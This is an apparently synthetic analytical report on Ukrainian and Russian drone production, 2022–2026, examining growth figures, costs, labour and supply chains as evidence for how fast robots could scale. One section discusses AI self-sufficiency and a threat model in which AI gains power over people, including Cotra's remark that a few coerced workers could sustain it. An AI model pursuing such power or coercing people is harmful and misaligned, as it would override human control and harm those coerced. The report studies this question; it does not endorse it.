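# Mass Drone Production in the Russia–Ukraine War as Evidence of How Fast Robots Can Scale Up

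## The drones, the terms and the question

The Russia–Ukraine war turned small, cheap military drones into a mass product. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, steered remotely by a person or by its own software. Cat Buchatskiy of the military analysis group Snake Island, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, estimates that Ukraine had about 3,000 uncrewed machines of every kind when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, 99% of them imported whole from China. By 2026 both countries were making millions of drones a year, and engineers had begun to add software that can finish an attack without a pilot. Ukrainian writers often use "drone" for uncrewed boats and land vehicles too. An uncrewed vehicle on wheels or tracks is a ground robot, which military texts often call a UGV (uncrewed ground vehicle).

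### Why armies wanted them

Ukraine lacked artillery shells. In 2022 Russian forces fired 40,000 to 60,000 rounds a day, roughly six to twelve times the 5,000 to 7,000 fired by Ukrainian forces, according to *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), a study by the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute. When shortages became severe in late 2023, Kyiv adopted small attack drones in large numbers to blunt Russian advances, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Revolution Is Forcing Europe to Rethink the Economics of War*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Buchatskiy adds that Ukraine was also short of money and could never match Russia soldier for soldier, so a cheap weapon with a pilot at a safe distance suited it. Drones made up for only part of the shell shortage, and *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Warsaw research centre OSW, expects them to remain a complement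 to conventional weapons.

Drone hardware was already on sale before the war. DJI, a Shenzhen company with about 70% of the world drone market, released its first camera quadcopter (an aircraft with four rotors) in 2013, according to *Moving Targets*, an article on drone terrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. It cost $629, flew for 15 minutes and could hover in wind by itself, so a beginner could use it at once. Hobbyists meanwhile raced lighter, faster quadcopters through hoops. The KSE Institute found that most Ukrainian drones in 2022 and 2023 ran on flight controllers, radio links and cameras adapted from this hobby market, which builders could easily buy online. Wartime production could therefore start without a new parts industry, a head start that matters for any lesson about other machines.

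### The main classes

A reconnaissance quadcopter is a consumer camera drone, typically a DJI Mavic, used for military purposes. It hovers near the front and sends back live video, which a small unit uses to find targets and correct artillery fire. Both armies also drop grenades from it. To see farther behind the front, they fly fixed-wing aircraft, some of which reach 100 to 150 kilometres beyond it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fixed-wing drone for the cost of a Daewoo Lanos* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian military still lacks enough of these aircraft because they are so expensive, and that cheaper models are spreading.

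A first-person-view (FPV) drone is derived from the racing quadcopter. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and flies it into the target, so most FPV drones make only one attack. An army that uses a thousand this week needs another thousand next week, which keeps orders high in a way that demand for vacuum cleaners or warehouse robots would not.

An FPV drone's weak point is its radio link. Jamming is radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, or between a drone and its navigation satellites. Engineers have found two main ways around it. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable in flight, and the pilot steers through this cable, which jamming cannot affect. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over the last few hundred metres to a target that a person has chosen. This gives the drone limited autonomy. Autonomy is the share of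 a task (navigating, finding, choosing, striking) that software does without a person, and it can differ between parts of the task. For example, a drone that follows a preset route to fixed coordinates navigates by itself but does not choose its target.

Long-range strike drones are larger one-way aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometres or more. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It is a propeller aircraft with a wingspan of about two metres and a cruising speed of about 190 kilometres an hour. Russia uses it to attack cities and power infrastructure, while Ukraine attacks refineries, depots and airfields with its own models. Culverwell (2026) reported in August that Russia's newer jet-powered models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, reach 600 kilometres an hour (*Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*).

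Interceptor drones destroy other drones in flight. The early ones differed little from ordinary FPV drones, but later designs have streamlined bodies and exceed 300 kilometres an hour. They can catch a propeller-driven Shahed but are too slow to chase down a jet-powered one. As of late August 2026, Ukraine had field-tested four possible defences against the jet models but had not settled on an effective one.

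| Class | Rough price | Rough range | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance quadcopter | up to $2,500 for a current Mavic | 8–10 km | price: *Moving Targets*; range: KSE Institute |
| FPV drone | under $500 | 10–20 km | price: *Moving Targets*; range: KSE Institute and *Moving Targets* |
| Long-range strike drone | $35,000–60,000 for the Shahed type | 300–2,000 km for Ukrainian models | price: UNITED24 Media; range: KSE Institute |
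| Interceptor drone | from $800 | 30 km or more for specialised models | KSE Institute |

These prices are approximate. A mid-sized FPV drone with 10-inch propellers costs 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (about $240 to $840 at 2025 exchange rates), depending on its equipment, according to vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026). A thermal camera or a spool of fibre can raise the price of a basic model by half. Livingstone (2026) prices interceptors at $1,000 in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, while the Sting, a widely used model, costs about $2,500 according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. The alternative, an American Patriot missile, costs more than $3 million. Stopping a jet-powered Geran costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine's top war charity names only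 way to save* (2026).

### How to measure the growth

News reports of "production" mix up three different counts. Capacity is what factories could make, contracts are what buyers have ordered, and deliveries are what makers have handed over. Capacity can be much larger than actual output. Just Security puts Ukraine's output of FPV drones at about 3 million in 2025 and its capacity in early 2026 at more than 8 million.

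With a consistent count for two successive years, one can compute the annual multiplier: one year's output divided by the previous year's. Doubling time, the time output takes to double at a given growth rate, expresses the same thing in months. If output grows steadily with an annual multiplier *m*, then after *t* months it stands at *m* to the power *t*/12 times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives:

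doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual multiplier)

A multiplier of 4 means a doubling every 6 months, a multiplier of 2 every 12 months, and a multiplier of 1.3 about every 32 months.

According to OSW, Ukraine made approximately 2.2 million drones of various types in 2024. OSW expected the number to exceed 4.5 million in 2025. Using 4.5 million gives a multiplier of 4.5 / 2.2, or about 2.05. Its natural logarithm is 0.716, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.716, or 11.6 months. This result depends on the forecast, and with 4 million drones the doubling time would be about 14 months. The count also treats an FPV drone and a long-range aircraft a hundred times its price as one unit each.

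A short doubling time means little when production starts from a tiny base. A workshop that goes from 100 drones one year to 1,000 the next has a doubling time of 3.6 months but still makes few drones. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, discount the six-month doubling time of humanoid robots partly for this reason. Doubling times also depend on the area covered. Denain and Rivière estimate that world drone production reached about 16 million in 2025 and had been doubling only every 33 months, so production can surge in one country at war while the world total grows much more slowly.

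### Why the case interests people who think about AI

AI systems can write software and design machines, but they depend on people to mine, build, wire and repair. AI's physical gap is the difference between what it can decide or design and what it can do in the material world without human hands. Forecasters disagree by decades about how long this gap will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the researcher Ajeya Cotra debate when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand its own machines, power and chip supply without human labour. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee argues that physical products need capital, factories and regulatory approval, and that putting 100 million or more robots to work could take 10 to 20 years even after a good humanoid prototype exists. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become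 self-sufficient within 10 years. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that once AI has taken over AI research, the rest will mainly be a matter of deploying it widely and "manufacturing enough actuators", the motors and other parts through which a machine moves things.

If Cotra is right, much depends on how fast factories can make moving machines. The drone war looks like a partial counterexample to the slow view, since Ukraine, a poor country under bombardment, went from making thousands of drones to making millions in about three years. But Lee worries at least as much about repair as about manufacturing, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will never pay for itself. FPV drones don't test that concern, since each has to survive only one flight.

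The case for treating the war as evidence about AI can be set out as four links:

1. Output really grew as fast as the reported figures imply.
2. The product is a robot in the relevant sense.
3. The growth would carry over to other robots.
4. Such machines would narrow AI's physical gap.

The growth figures depend on official counts, company accounts and customs records. Governments at war have reasons to announce large numbers, but these can be partly checked against imports of motors, cameras and finished aircraft. Counts of drones seen in attacks are a poor substitute for factory counts because about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are foam-and-plywood decoys, according to Defence-UA figures cited in C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

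Drones are robots by the usual definition. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists them beside self-driving cars and humanoids, while noting that robotics and AI do not always go together. The definition settles little in the argument about AI, because an ordinary FPV drone relies on a human pilot to see and decide, and on other people to prepare and launch it. Front-line observation shows how much human work each successful flight takes, and reports on autonomy show how much of that work software has taken over. But the pilot already controls the drone through a video feed and a stream of commands, so an AI system good enough to replace the pilot would not need a new body.

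Comparing drones with other products helps show how far the evidence from drones applies to robots in general. A demand shock, which is a sudden, large rise in demand, increased drone output, as demand shocks did for aircraft, tanks and shells in other wars. But Denain and Rivière point out that drone production can multiply before anyone builds a dedicated factory, whereas humanoids need both new factories and high-precision gear units that are in short supply. Ground robots in the same war are a closer test because they have the same buyers and are needed as urgently, but their hardware is heavier and more complicated than that of drones.

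The evidence for the last link is mostly theoretical argument, with little data. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that large-scale production of drones and robots will become nearly inevitable for any state that wants to defend its position in future conflicts. If so, armies will pay for large fleets of machines whether or not anyone wants to give AI a body. Those machines would be good at destroying things like power stations but unable to run them, so AI might gain power over people while it still depends on them. In the debate with Lee, Cotra remarks that if AI ever needed only a few thousand human workers to keep going, a small number of coerced people could be enough.

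## Production figures for Ukraine and Russia, 2022–2026

Official counts of drone production come mostly from speeches, press releases and intelligence briefings. Ukraine classifies most of its arms purchases, as OSW notes, and Russia discloses even less. The counts leave little doubt that output grew enormously in both countries. Annual growth rates are much harder to establish, because officials switch between figures for capacity, contracts and deliveries, and between FPV drones and all drones, often without saying so.

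### Ukraine's annual totals

The totals usually quoted for Ukraine count only FPV drones in 2022 (3,000 to 5,000) and drones of all types after that: about 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. In January 2026 the government planned to make 7 million that year. By June President Volodymyr Zelensky expected about 10 million by the end of the year and thought the country could make twice as many (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). In July he said Ukraine was already making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*).

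The June figure is a forecast and the July figure is an annual rate, so neither counts drones already made. An industry that first reaches a rate of 10 million a year in July will have made fewer than 5 million so far that year.

In late November, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a newer, personal estimate that Ukraine would produce 8 to 9 million FPV drones this year, excluding bombers, fixed-wing aircraft and interceptors. The headline of РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* describes these drones as already built, but Firsov was estimating the total for the whole year. Ten months earlier, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) put production capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Firsov's estimate is very close to that figure, so he may have been repeating what factories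 could make.

| Year | Number of drones | Kind of count | Types covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | reported output | FPV |
| 2023 | about 800,000 | reported output | all |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | reported output | all |
| 2024 | 1.6 million | contracts | all |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | reported output | all |
| 2025 | about 3 million | deliveries | FPV |
| 2026 | more than 8 million a year | capacity (January) | FPV |
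| 2026 | 7 million | plan (January) | all |
| 2026 | about 10 million | forecast (June) | all |
| 2026 | 8–9 million | private estimate (November) | FPV |
| undated | 20 million a year | target | all |

"Reported output" here means the number of drones that officials or analysts say factories made. But that number may come from delivery records, since the army is by far the largest customer.

The all-drone totals give these growth rates:

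| Period | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 160–267 | about 1.5 months |
| 2023–2024 | 2.75 | about 8 months |
| 2024–2025 | 1.8 | about 14 months |
| 2025–2026, if the forecast of 10 million holds | 2.5 | about 9 months |

The growth rate in the first row is close to worthless, because it divides a count of all drones by a count of FPV drones only, and because its starting point is so small that even a small error would change the result substantially. Yet most of the spectacular claims about Ukrainian production rely on the 2022 figure. Growth from roughly 4,000 drones in 2022 to 4 million in 2025 is a thousandfold increase, or a factor of ten every year, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. From 2023 to 2025, output grew fivefold, with a doubling time of about 10 months.

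If officials in 2022 overlooked 16,000 drones that volunteers had built in garages, adding them to that year's total would cut the three-year increase from a thousandfold to two-hundredfold and lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.7 months. An error of the same size in the 2024 or 2025 total would make no visible difference. At the 2025 rate, Ukrainian factories made 16,000 drones in a day and a half.

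Ukraine's annual drone output grew more steadily in absolute terms than the multipliers suggest. It rose by about 0.8 million drones in 2023, 1.4 million in 2024 and 1.8 million in 2025. A jump to 10 million in 2026 is possible, but it would add 6 million in one year and break the pattern of slowing percentage growth.

Ukraine entered 2026 with factories that could make far more FPV drones than they had been making. Manufacturers with idle capacity can expand output as soon as someone pays for it, so this kind of growth reflects how fast funding arrives more than how fast a country can build factories. The factories also expanded quickly at some point, but capacity figures don't show clearly when. The National Security and Defense Council puts the projected capacity of the whole defence industry in 2026 at $55 billion, 55 times the level at the start of the full-scale invasion. That ratio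 starts from a base of only $1 billion and includes capacity for weapons that nobody has ordered.

Defence minister Yevhen Khmara told European ministers in November that Ukraine intends to double drone supplies again in 2027, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Україна планує подвоїти випуск дронів у 2027 році* (2026). Drones would then account for over half of the armed forces' weapons needs. Khmara was also asking the ministers to help pay for the increase, so the target is best read as part of a funding request.

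### How a 270% rise became 370%

In October 2026 the Kyiv Independent ran the headline "Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026". The article, Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, draws on a ministry release about the Defence Procurement Agency, the body that buys most of the army's drones. The ministry's wording is available in Укрінформ's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026), and it contains four separate comparisons:

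- The agency has contracted for 300% more drones of all types in 2026 than in the previous year.
- In recent months it has contracted for about 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025.
- Its contracts for FPV drones in 2026 already exceed those for all of 2025 by 54%.
- Deliveries have grown almost 3.7 times.

The headline is based on the fourth comparison, with several changes. Growing 3.7 times is a rise of 270%, since the original amount accounts for the first 100%. The article also applies the ministry's figure for FPV drones to drones in general. The figure covers what one agency received, while total production also includes drones that reach the front by other routes, such as volunteers and units' own purchases. The agency's deliveries can therefore rise simply because it takes over a larger share of the buying.

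The ministry also did not state which months it was comparing. The agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. If deliveries in 2026 had already reached 3.7 times the 2025 total, the army would have received 8.9 million by early October. But if the agency's 2025 orders were about as large as its 2025 deliveries, a 54% increase means it had ordered only 3.7 million in 2026. Both numbers could be right if many of the drones delivered in 2026 were ordered in 2025. More likely, the ministry compared deliveries with a period in early 2025 when they were low. Either way, the 3.7-fold increase does not measure annual growth in Ukrainian production.

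One strength of the agency's records is that a large increase in deliveries must mean a large increase in Ukrainian assembly, because the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine puts the domestic share of its drone purchases at 95% (*95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made*). The evidence would be far more useful if officials published monthly totals, but they tend to publish ratios. In May 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described supplies in the first four months of the year as "already an entirely different scale" compared with all of 2025, but gave no totals (*Pace of drone supplies to Ukraine's Armed Forces has increased significantly*, 2026).

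### Three numbers for FPV drones in 2025

Totals for Ukraine's FPV drones in 2025 conflict, even though the year is over. OSW expected Ukraine to make over 2 million. Particle.news' *Ukraine Reports 3 Million FPV Drones Supplied to Its Armed Forces* (2025) gives 3 million, which matches Just Security's output figure. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) gives figures for part of the supply, with 2.4 million FPV drones coming directly through the Defence Procurement Agency and 200,000 drones of various kinds through DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where combat units choose their own equipment.

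These figures can all be roughly right. OSW's was a forecast of the minimum. The agency's 2.4 million leaves out some channels, and even with the marketplace added, about 400,000 of the 3 million would have to come from elsewhere. But the growth rate depends on which 2025 figure is used. Firsov's 8 million in 2026 would be a fourfold increase from 2 million, or a 2.7-fold increase from 3 million.

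According to the Euromaidan Press headline, drone output rose 2.5-fold in 2025, whereas the totals for all drones rose only 1.8-fold. If the 2.5 refers to those 3 million FPV drones, Ukraine supplied about 1.2 million FPV drones in 2024. Subtracting FPV drones from the totals leaves about 1 million other drones in both years, so cheap FPV drones would account for nearly all the growth in 2025. This conclusion is fragile because the 2025 total of "at least 4 million" is a minimum. If the total was 4.5 million, production of other types grew by half.

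Growth rates look even higher for a single type of drone. According to OSW, Ukrainian units received their first domestic fibre-optic drones in April 2025, and the agency delivered 374,000 by the end of the year. By April 2026 it had delivered another 92% of that number, or about 344,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about three times the average monthly rate of 2025, at a time when the price of fibre varied between two and six times its earlier level. But a fibre-optic drone is largely an FPV drone with a different link to its pilot, and a workshop that switches to it may make fewer radio-controlled drones. Adding up the growth of each new variant would therefore exaggerate the industry's growth.

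### Checking the counts against money

Monetary figures provide a partial check on unit counts. They also give a better idea of how much manufacturing is going on, because unit counts don't reflect each drone's size or price.

According to OSW, Ukrainian industry sold aircraft worth 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022, 23.6 billion in 2023 and 42.9 billion in 2024. Sales grew by a factor of 1.7 in the first year and 1.8 in the second, with doubling times of about 16 and 14 months. Unit counts grew much faster from 2022 to 2023, partly because the sales figures cover all aircraft, including older products, and so start from a larger base. Cheap FPV drones also made up a growing part of output, which raised the number of units faster than their value. The amounts are in current hryvnias, so real growth was slower after inflation.

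The sales figure is probably too low, however. Dividing 42.9 billion hryvnias by the 2.2 million drones of 2024 gives an average of 19,500 hryvnias, or less than $500, per drone. That is normal for an FPV drone, but the 2.2 million also included heavy bombers, reconnaissance aircraft and long-range strike drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. In 2024 the state ordered 1.6 million drones for 114 billion hryvnias, a much higher average of about 71,000 hryvnias each. Companies in the sector reported revenues of up to 100 billion hryvnias for the same year.

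The three values for 2024 are 43, 100 and 114 billion hryvnias. Some of the gap must come from different definitions. Contracts can run into the next year, company revenue can include products other than drones, and a firm registered as an electronics maker may not appear under aircraft. Still, the gap is so large that the financial data can't confirm the 2.2 million figure to within even a factor of two.

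Revenue grew similarly, from over 44 billion hryvnias in 2023 to at most 100 billion in 2024, a factor of no more than 2.3. The best financial evidence for 2026 is the value of contracts signed, which was 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of the year, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Across all of these series, value doubles in about 10 to 16 months.

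The contract value also provides a rough check on Zelensky's figure of 10 million. By May 2026, the army had received 485,000 drones and other items worth 31.4 billion hryvnias through the DOT-Chain marketplace, according to *Half million drones for front* (2026). The average was about 65,000 hryvnias per item, close to the 2024 figure of 71,000. At these prices, 333.6 billion hryvnias would buy 4.7 to 5.2 million drones in half a year, or about 10 million a year.

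The agreement is encouraging, but the test is crude. Drones ordered in June may not be delivered until December or later, and a larger share of expensive long-range drones would lower the estimate. Still, the test shows that the government was signing contracts on roughly the scale needed for 10 million drones. By the same test, half of 333.6 billion hryvnias, at 71,000 each, would have bought about 2.3 million drones in the first half of 2025, which is consistent with at least 4 million for the whole year.

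### Ukraine's interceptors and long-range drones

Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council, which also reports an eightfold increase in capacity. That increase began from a small base. In December the armed forces received nearly 950 interceptors a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Nearly 950 anti-Shahed interceptor drones per day*. At that rate the month's deliveries came to about 29,000, more than a quarter of the year's output. December's daily rate was more than three times the 2025 average, so the annual total is a poor guide to the rate at the start of 2026.

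Long-range drones are harder to count because officials give production capacity in dollars. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) puts this capacity at about $25 billion a year. It also reports that Ukraine used six times as many long-range drones in 2025 as in 2024, but gives neither total.

A sustained launch rate sets an approximate minimum for supply, because no country can keep launching more drones than it makes or imports once its stocks have run down. In August 2026 Zelensky said Ukraine was launching an average of over 300 long-range drones a day and set a goal of 1,000 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Zelensky calls for Ukraine to launch 1,000 drones at Russia daily*). Three hundred a day is about 110,000 a year. If each drone costs as much as a Shahed, $35,000 to $60,000, that comes to about $4 billion to $7 billion a year,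 far below the claimed capacity. A thousand a day would cost $13 billion to $22 billion a year, also within that capacity.

This comparison is only rough, because the "Deep Strike" segment includes missiles and Ukrainian drones vary widely in price. Ukraine plans to make just over 1,000 Palyanytsia drones, one of the more advanced models, in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Unleash Hundreds of Neptune Missiles and Over 1,000 Palyanytsia Drones*. That is about three a day, so most of the 300 daily launches must be of simpler aircraft.

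Money and allied preferences may matter as much as the factories do. Ukraine plans to triple its deep strikes with European support, although Washington has asked it to prioritise front-line defence and shorter-range strikes (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*).

### Russian figures and who supplies them

The main problem with the figures for Russia is that they come from opposite sides of the war in different years. President Vladimir Putin gave figures of about 140,000 drones for 2023 and more than 1.5 million for 2024, including roughly 4,000 FPV drones a day. At that rate, FPV drones would total nearly 1.5 million a year, almost all of the 2024 figure. The later estimates come mainly from Ukraine. Its General Staff believes Russia plans to make over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, РБК-Україна reports. Ukrainian intelligence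 gave Bloomberg a similar figure, 7.3 million, along with 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types.

| Year | Number of drones | Kind of count | Types covered | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 140,000 | deliveries | all | Putin |
| 2024 | more than 1.5 million | reported output | all | Putin |
| 2025 | about 4 million (by subtraction) | estimated output | FPV | Ukrainian General Staff |
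| 2026 | more than 7 million | plan | FPV | Ukrainian General Staff |
| 2026 | more than 100,000 | orders | probably long-range | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| 2027 | 20 million | plan for use | all | EU defence commissioner |

Putin's two figures imply that production grew elevenfold in one year, with a doubling time of three and a half months. The increase is so large in large part because production started from a low base, as it did in Ukraine, and the 2023 count may leave out drones that volunteers built or bought for the troops. Ukraine's estimates of Russian production imply a multiplier of about 1.75 for 2025–2026, with a doubling time of 15 months. Comparing Putin's total for 2024 with Ukraine's estimate for 2025 would give a multiplier of 2.7, but this would reflect differences between the two governments' figures as well as the growth of Russian industry.

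Each side has a reason to quote large numbers. Putin wants to show that Russian industry has caught up after a slow start. Kyiv needs allies to pay for its drones and can support its requests by citing a Russian programme of 7 million. The similarity between the General Staff's figure and the one given to Bloomberg is weak evidence that either is accurate, since both come from the Ukrainian military and perhaps from the same intelligence.

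The sources' interest in the numbers they give is clearest in the figure for 2027. *20 миллионов дронов* (Билык, 2026) reports that EU defence commissioner Andrius Kubilius warned in November that Russia plans to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027. He gave the warning as the EU was preparing new funding for Ukrainian weapons, and Zelensky had named the same round number in July as Ukraine's own target. The warning may still be true, but its figure is not a sound basis for calculating a growth rate.

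Estimates for long-range drones are somewhat firmer, because a few large plants make them and some of the plants' documents have leaked. Russia assembles the Geran-2 mainly at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Ukrainian military intelligence put Alabuga's output at 2,738 drones in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024. The 2024 rate is equivalent to about 7,700 drones a year, or 2.8 times the 2023 output, which implies a doubling time of about eight months.

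More recent evidence comes from documents of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, which also produces carbon fibre. According to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), a new carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan could supply bodies for 28,000 more drones a year and raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029. If both numbers describe the same increase, output before it is 28,000 / 0.78, or about 36,000 drones a year. That is nearly 100 a day and almost five times the 2024 rate.

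Ukrainian military intelligence puts Russia's drone order for 2026 at more than 100,000, according to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). Ukrainian analysts see the order as an attempt to exhaust air defences, which suggests it is for long-range drones, perhaps including cheap decoys. Decoys would account for part of the gap between 36,000 and 100,000. Some of the order may also go to other plants, or go unfilled.

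Russian drone spending also appears set to rise. Zelensky said that Moscow intends to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions (one-way drones that can circle while waiting for a target). He cited Russian documents that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained, as Fratsyvir (2026) reported in September in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*. That money would buy 200,000 to 340,000 propeller-driven Shaheds, but the actual number of drones would presumably be lower because jet engines are expensive.

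Of these figures, the Rosatom plan gives the strongest reason for caution about extrapolating from the FPV boom. An increase of 78% between 2026 and 2029 is about 21% a year, or a doubling every three and a half years. This is the growth that one new plant for one material would allow, and other suppliers could add to it. But it is several times slower than the growth Russia achieved while it was still filling the assembly halls at Alabuga.

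## Who makes the drones, and from what parts

Drone assembly in Ukraine grew much faster than the production of parts. The country went from a handful of drone makers to hundreds within about two years, but most of the motors, cameras and chips came from existing Chinese factories. Company registers and factory accounts document the growth of assembly fairly well. Evidence on parts comes mainly from customs data, which has large gaps.

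### From kitchens to factories

Buchatskiy told ChinaTalk that at the start of the full-scale invasion, Ukrainian soldiers who wanted a small drone usually had to bring their own. Volunteers bought DJI Mavics in bulk and later began building FPV drones at home. An instructor, one of twelve people involved with drones who were interviewed for *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025), compared assembling the drones to advanced Lego and knew grandmothers who had built hundreds of them.

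Some of the early workshops became large companies. Buchatskiy describes one that made almost nothing in its garage in 2022 and 2023 and nearly went broke, but has since opened a factory in Germany. The biggest FPV makers took two to three years to reach mass production, without venture capital. Their plants, many of them underground, now cover hundreds of thousands of square feet. Small workshops also survive. Koziuk and Sologoub (2026), in *A peek into game-changing drone industry of Ukraine*, mention people who assemble drones in kitchens from parts bought on the Chinese shopping site AliExpress, as well as firms that can make about 1.5 million drones a year.

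Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers before the invasion and about 500 in 2025, according to government figures in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *A First Point View*. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a study of the supply chain, estimates that there were 87 in 2023 and already more than 500 in 2024. Stricter definitions give much lower numbers:

| What is counted | Number of firms | Source |
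|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, by the government's count (2025) | about 500 | Georgetown Security Studies Review |
| Companies active in the sector (2025) | at least 150 | KSE Institute |
| Producers on the DOT-Chain marketplace, including makers of jamming equipment (February 2026) | 135 | Koziuk and Sologoub |
| Firms with government contracts (2025) | about 100 | Georgetown Security Studies Review |
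| Market leaders (2026) | 40–50 | Just Security |

Most of the 500 are presumably firms that have registered or built a prototype but sell few drones. The company register is consistent with this. OSW counted 41 new aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. The total, 463, is close to the government's figure, but the category also includes makers of crewed aircraft and spacecraft, and a newly registered company may never deliver anything. The register is therefore better evidence of how many people wanted to enter the business than of how many companies supply drones. At the early 2025 rate, more than 300 companies would have registered in a year.

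The explanation for the growth in Ukraine's drone output depends on whether the country has 500 makers or 150. By the usual totals, annual output rose 800- to 1,300-fold between 2022 and 2025. If there were 500 firms in 2025, the number of makers grew 71-fold and average output per firm grew 11- to 19-fold, so most of the growth came from new entrants. If there were 150, the number of makers grew 21-fold and average output per firm grew 37- to 62-fold, so the expansion of individual firms mattered more. The second explanation is more likely. The KSE Institute found in its review of the 2025 defence market that leading producers still take a large share of revenue, and a single firm making 1.5 million drones a year could have supplied more than a third of the 2025 total.

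According to the same review, market statistics also undercount drones, because they omit those that some brigades build for their own use and never sell.

### How much labour a drone takes

Manufacturers rarely publish their output and headcount together, and Russian strikes on drone plants give them good reason not to. Buchatskiy says some plants have hundreds of employees and one factory makes 10,000 drones a month. If we assume that 200 to 500 people work at that factory, it makes roughly 20 to 50 drones per worker each month.

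Soldering time provides a check on the factory estimate. Soldering one FPV drone takes up to 45 minutes, according to a press report cited by Matlack and colleagues. At that rate, a person who only soldered, for 160 hours a month, could solder about 210 drones. The factory estimate is four to ten times lower, which seems reasonable because factory staff also fit parts, test and pack the drones, buy supplies and improve the design.

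If each worker assembles 20 to 50 drones a month, building the roughly 3 million FPV drones of 2025 would have taken 5,000 to 12,500 workers, and building 10 million a year would take 17,000 to 42,000. A country of about 30 million people can find that many assemblers even during a war, but engineers are scarcer. More than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left Ukraine since 2022, and one large defence company in Kyiv has over 700 unfilled technical vacancies, according to Just Security.

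These estimates exclude the Chinese workers who made the motors, boards and cameras, and the soldiers who take many drones apart after delivery and rebuild them. Buchatskiy says that units almost always replace the video transmitter, because the factory can't know which frequencies will be free of jamming. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive.

Volunteers also supplied part of the labour and left their hours out of the price. A senior adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry told Matlack and colleagues that a Western country could hardly match such prices. The often-quoted $500 price of an FPV drone is therefore a poor guide to what a similar machine would cost from a commercial factory with paid staff.

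### Why assembly could spread so fast

Builders can buy an FPV drone's modules ready-made, so a new workshop needs little special machinery and doesn't have to wait for a toolmaker or for a supplier to set up a production line. Hundreds of workshops could therefore expand at the same time, each with its own money and its own contacts in China. Computer-controlled cutting machines are hard to obtain, but Buchatskiy considers transport and Chinese export rules a bigger obstacle. Having so many separate buyers made purchases harder for China to block than if they had all gone through one central importer.

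Makers also learned quickly from the people who used their drones. Soldiers and engineers shared group chats, and some instructors went to the front to see what failed. Developing a prototype used to take three to five years and now takes two to three months, according to a report cited by Matlack and colleagues. Being close to the front matters most when jamming changes. In *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026), an analyst says a Ukrainian maker can redesign a locally built part within days, while getting a change through a foreign supply chain can take months.

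Dispersing production protects it from air strikes. The instructor who compared drones to Lego said that garages staffed by civilians were safer than large factories but slower, because people did everything by hand. To reduce the risk, larger companies have moved underground or split production across several sites. Many are in western Ukraine, though Buchatskiy attributes this to the shorter supply route from Poland, since no cargo planes land in the country.

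### The state as customer

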